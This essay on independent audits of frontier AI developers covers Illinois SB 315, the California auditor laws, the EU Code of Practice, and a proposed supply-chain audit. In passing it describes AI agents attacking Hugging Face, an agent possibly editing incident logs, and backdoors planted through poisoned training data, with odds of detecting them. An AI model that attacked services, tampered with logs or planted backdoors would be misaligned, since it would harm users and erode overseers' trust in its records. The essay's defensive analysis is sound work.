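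Evaluators who work inside the company can notice things that a visitor wouldn't, such as a log that has a gap every weekend. Time matters because investigators can miss things at first, as in METR's investigation at OpenAI, where they understood one important part of the attack only on their third visit. But evaluators who rely on a company for their desks, passes and data may become reluctant to upset it.

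### What the law requires

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires such audits.

The duty falls on "large frontier developers". A company belongs to this group if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the process works like this:

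1. The developer writes and publishes a framework describing how it deals with ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and its response to critical safety incidents.
2. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, it hires an independent auditor every year.
3. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.
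4. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

A bad audit report can lead to a fine only if the attorney general sues. A developer can violate the Act by skipping the audit or by failing to follow its own framework. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for the companies involved and far below the European Commission's maximum fines.

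The audit also covers only the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section. An auditor would therefore check whether the developer has a process for incidents and follows it, but wouldn't formally have to check whether it told the state about them. Many auditors would probably notice a missing report anyway.

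Illinois only requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, so the audit mostly checks a company against its own policy. A developer could reduce its risk of failing by putting less in its framework. The auditor must also assess internal controls, which limits this a little, because the auditor can criticize a weak control even if the developer never promised a better one.

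Large developers will have duties in Illinois before the audits start. From January 1, 2027, they must have a disclosure statement on file with the state to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and must pay their share of the cost of administering the law. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but doesn't list suppliers.

California is regulating AI auditors but not requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. According to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization", a label for those with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for revoking the label, for example after a conflict of interest or a lapse in the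 auditor's own cybersecurity.

The companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, auditors must register before selling a covered audit, and anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). GovBuddy's copy of SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an ordinary security test might not count.

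The more ambitious July version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law has no commission and focuses on criteria for choosing auditors. It gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the court can consider that an auditor examined the system under a recognized standard, although that doesn't settle the case.

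Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers that sign are supposed to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't explain what that means in practice. The requirement is mainly to test models, so a developer could meet it without showing the evaluator a list of its suppliers.

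### What companies have promised

The voluntary White House Accord provides for outside auditors, but they have no common standard to apply yet. The six companies that signed the accord are themselves writing the minimum standards the auditors will judge them by. Those standards are due by January 31, 2027.

A developer could comply with Illinois's law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state had recognized as equivalent. To count as equivalent, the federal measure must require independent audits. The accord by itself probably wouldn't qualify, because it is an unenforceable agreement with companies. It might qualify if a federal agency turned it into formal guidance with strict audits.

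In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Neither company is legally required to keep its promise. The value of these promises will depend on what the evaluators may read, whether the company can dismiss them and what they can publish afterwards.

Anthropic had already proposed in June what a law should require. Under its proposal, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would see the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report. The evaluator could question the company and would publish a review, including an opinion on whether the redactions in the public version of the report were justified. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information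 but could otherwise publish freely, including criticism of how the company had treated it.

Those would be good terms for embedded evaluators too, and much better than METR's, which let OpenAI remove any non-public information from METR's report. However, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. Tampering with a developer's data or software is covered only where it contributes to one of those risks, so an evaluator could follow the proposal fully without asking where the training data came from.

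### Proposals for more demanding audits

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. An evaluator negotiating with a large company can point to this common minimum instead of asking for each condition as a favor. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and it concerns how outsiders carry out an evaluation, so a developer could meet every condition for a study of its model's hacking ability while nobody looked at its suppliers.

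Brundage and colleagues propose much broader audits, in which private auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against outside standards and its own policies. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Information security includes theft of weights and sabotage of models, so a supply-chain audit would fit in fairly easily.

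The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell a reader how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is roughly the best of what evaluators do now. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. The proposal recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
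- **AAL-3** requires the auditor to take still less for granted. It isn't feasible yet, for technical and organizational reasons.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

In a supply chain audit, an AAL-1 auditor might read the developer's account of how it checks training data and ask questions about it. At AAL-2, the auditor might choose some datasets and trace them through the company's own systems. At AAL-4, the auditor would need to know that the company hadn't prepared false records, which would probably require tamper-proof logs from the machines that did the training.

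AAL-1 audits are so new that Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first. They also checked their risk categories against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that they covered every case involving both frontier AI and very significant harm. This is a weak test for supply-chain problems, because a hidden backdoor is unlikely to appear in the database.

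The proposal has nearly 50 co-authors, not all of whom endorse every part of it. Several work for organizations that already evaluate AI or test products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain work if audits became normal. This interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, and people who have tried to examine AI companies are well placed to know what they lacked.

### A supply-chain audit of one developer

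None of these documents sets out a supply-chain audit step by step. Suppose an auditor spends six weeks at a developer that sells a hosted model and also publishes a smaller open-weight one. The audit could have five parts.

The auditor starts with the inventory of outside components, because a company can't check parts it doesn't know it has. The developer hands over its list of libraries, datasets, base models, add-ons and hosting services. The auditor then picks 60 components running on the company's machines and looks for each of them on the list. If 5% of the components are missing from the list, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. The auditor can also name a library with a recent flaw and time how long the staff take to find every place they use it.

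**The origin and integrity of weights and data** are harder to check. For weights, the auditor can compute a hash of the files on the machines that serve customers and compare it with the hash recorded when training finished. If the hashes differ, somebody changed the model after training, and there should be a record of who did it and why. The same check works for the open-weight model on the hub.

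A matching hash doesn't rule out a backdoor that came in with the training data, and searching the data directly is unlikely to find it. If an attacker slipped 250 poisoned documents into a collection of a billion, an auditor who read a million at random would have only about a 22% chance of seeing even one, and might not recognize it. The auditor would do better to examine how documents get into the collection. They could ask who approves a new source, whether the company keeps the version it downloaded, and whether a contractor could add a file without anyone noticing.

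Auditing **access to weights** is closer to ordinary security work. The auditor asks for a list of every account that can read or change the weights, including those belonging to contractors, cloud providers and the company's own AI agents. Former employees shouldn't be on it. Accounts that can change the weights deserve more attention than those that can only read them, because tampering can hurt everyone who uses the model, while theft mostly hurts the developer. With permission, the auditor could also try copying a harmless file the size of the weights out of the building to see whether an alarm goes off.

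**How a company handles reports** is easy to test. With the approval of one senior manager, the auditor sends three invented reports under an ordinary researcher's name: one about the website, one about a library and one about the model's behavior. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses people. The auditor should therefore check whether a report sent to the wrong address reaches the right team. The auditor should also read some reports the company rejected and find out whether it passed on flaws that affected its suppliers or competitors.

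**Incident logs** come last. The auditor should start from alerts, because the company has already decided which of them to call incidents. An auditor who looked only at confirmed incidents could have missed OpenAI's wrong decision of June 27, at least until the server failed. The auditor should also check that an AI agent can't edit the log, and compare the number of serious events in it with the number the company has reported to the authorities.

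Illinois and the EU's Code of Practice each cover some of this:

| Part of the audit | Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of outside components | No | Some documentation of training data, but no full inventory |
| Origin and integrity of weights and data | Partly: protecting unreleased weights from unauthorized changes | Partly: protecting unreleased weights and checking training data for tampering |
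| Access to weights | Yes, for unreleased weights | Yes, for unreleased weights |
| Handling of reports | Partly: the developer must publish a way to contact it | Partly: users and others must be able to report serious incidents |
| Incident logs | Partly: a process for critical safety incidents | Partly: records of serious incidents |

In Illinois, an independent auditor will check the items in that column. Under the Code, the developer is mostly expected to do these things itself, while outside evaluators concentrate on the models. California's two laws require none of the five because they don't require an audit. The White House Accord can't be judged on this until its standards are published.

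The gap in the first row matters most for the supply chain. Both schemes protect finished weights fairly well, but neither requires a developer to show an auditor everything that went into making them. The Illinois agency probably can't fix this by itself, because the Act lists the ten subjects that a framework must cover, but the state's legislature could add another.

### Can an auditor afford to fail its client?

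A long-standing objection to audits is that the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors, and both collapsed after frauds. Brundage and colleagues use these cases to warn against auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The risk is greater in AI because there are so few frontier developers. If a small auditing firm has two of them as clients, a harsh report about one could cost it half its income.

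The Illinois Act bars the most obvious conflicts of interest. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer can still hire a friendlier auditor the next year, and the Act doesn't say how long an auditor must wait before taking a job with the company it has just examined.

California is only slightly stricter. Under AB 1405, auditors can't look for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months after finishing, according to CalMatters' record of the changes. That rule was better, because an auditor who hopes to work for the developer later has a reason to write a favorable report, even before applying.

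Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, public disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for the easiest auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the American board that inspects the accountants of public companies, that could remove an auditor's accreditation. The last idea seems the most useful, because an auditor would then risk losing its whole business and not only a client.

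A public body could solve the payment problem fairly simply by collecting the fee from the developer and choosing the auditor. Illinois already collects money from large developers to cover the cost of administering the law, so part of the system is in place. The change would need new legislation and would give state officials more influence over the results, which some critics would dislike even more than the current arrangement.

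### Too few auditors and too few visits

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". Its representative told legislators that AI auditing has no objective standards and no professional framework for judging an auditor's quality, according to Citizen Portal, a site that covers government meetings. She thought a registry without clear standards would lead to poor audits and make people distrust them.

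This is a good objection about timing. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, a year before California has to open its registry, and Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but doesn't set up a body to check it. But the objection is less convincing as a reason to wait, because professions tend to develop standards by doing the work. The law affects only a handful of companies at first, so a few good audit teams would be enough.

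Finding the right mix of skills may be harder. Illinois wants auditors who have worked with experts in the safety of frontier models. Someone who knows how to test a model for biological risks may not know how to trace a software package back to its maintainer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organizations hire subcontractors or work together, which would suit a supply-chain audit.

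Audits can also go out of date quickly. A developer may change its model, filters or libraries every week, and an auditor who visits once a year sees only one version. If OpenAI had passed an audit in April 2026, the certificate would still have looked valid when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding so that it expires when something important changes. They would combine occasional deep examinations with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

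An annual audit is still reasonable for things that change slowly, such as whether responders have the authority to stop an evaluation at two in the morning. That authority mattered more in June than the version of any model. By contrast, a component inventory that was complete in January could be badly out of date by March, so it would be better to check how the company updates the inventory than to certify it.

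### Secrecy and the auditor's own access

A developer can redact the public version of an Illinois audit to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can. The state's right of access is also subject to redactions, even though the Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted reports the state holds from public records requests. Officials may therefore see some unredacted reports, but the Act doesn't clearly give them a right to see them.

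Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a published list of the outside software in a developer's training system, with the weaknesses an auditor found in each part, would be very useful to a thief. But a company can use the same argument to hide an embarrassing finding. Anthropic's idea of having the evaluator comment publicly on the redactions would help, because readers would learn that something important was missing without learning what it was. The developer could also give a full copy to a few cleared officials, which would make it harder to mislead the regulator as well as the public.

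Independent audits create their own security risk, because an auditor who can access the weights, read about unpatched flaws and interview security staff is a good target for spies. If one firm audits several developers, an intruder who breaks into that firm might get useful information about all of them. Outside testing has other hazards, since several of the year's break-ins happened while companies were testing models' hacking skills.

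Illinois lets developers make auditors work on site, restrict what they copy and control their notes. These precautions are sensible, but a company could also use them to make the work very slow. An auditor who can't keep notes may struggle to prove a finding if the developer disputes it. One compromise would be to keep the notes in a locked system on the company's premises, with a log of any changes.

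Most of the sample audit doesn't require dangerous access. The auditor needs to see the weights' hash, not a copy of the weights, and can watch an employee calculate it. Company staff can also search the list of accounts while the auditor watches. The auditor must trust what appears on the screen, and needing that trust is roughly what separates the lower assurance levels from the highest one.

### The companies that nobody would audit

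Illinois's law wouldn't cover most of the supply chain. The small company with the customer-service agent and the fine-tuner who planted the backdoor are far below both thresholds, and the developer of a small open-weight base model probably is too. Hosting other people's models doesn't make a hub a frontier developer, even if millions of users download them.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face doesn't by itself change this. The Act counts the revenue of affiliates, but the audit would apply only if Nvidia or Hugging Face also trained a model above the computing threshold. Even then, it would examine how the developer managed the risks from its frontier models, not how quickly the hub removes malicious files uploaded by others.

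Auditing a few big developers protects many users from flaws in popular hosted models, because those models end up in a very large number of products. It doesn't protect them from the backdoored copy, which somebody made after the base model's developer had finished its work. Requiring the small company to pay for an audit wouldn't be sensible either, since the audit might cost more than the agent saves.

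Customers could spread the benefits of auditing. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits from AI suppliers when buying systems for hospitals or defense, and they expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. A hospital could also ask its supplier where each model came from, which would give the supplier a reason to avoid models from anonymous fine-tuners.

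Auditing the largest hubs would probably do more for the small company than another audit of a frontier developer. An auditor could upload harmless test files to see whether the scanners caught them, measure how long the hub took to answer reports, and check whether it warned people who had already downloaded a bad model. One audit would cover a service that millions of people use. California's new laws do not prevent a hub from hiring an auditor voluntarily, and Nvidia could promise an audit before the sale closes.
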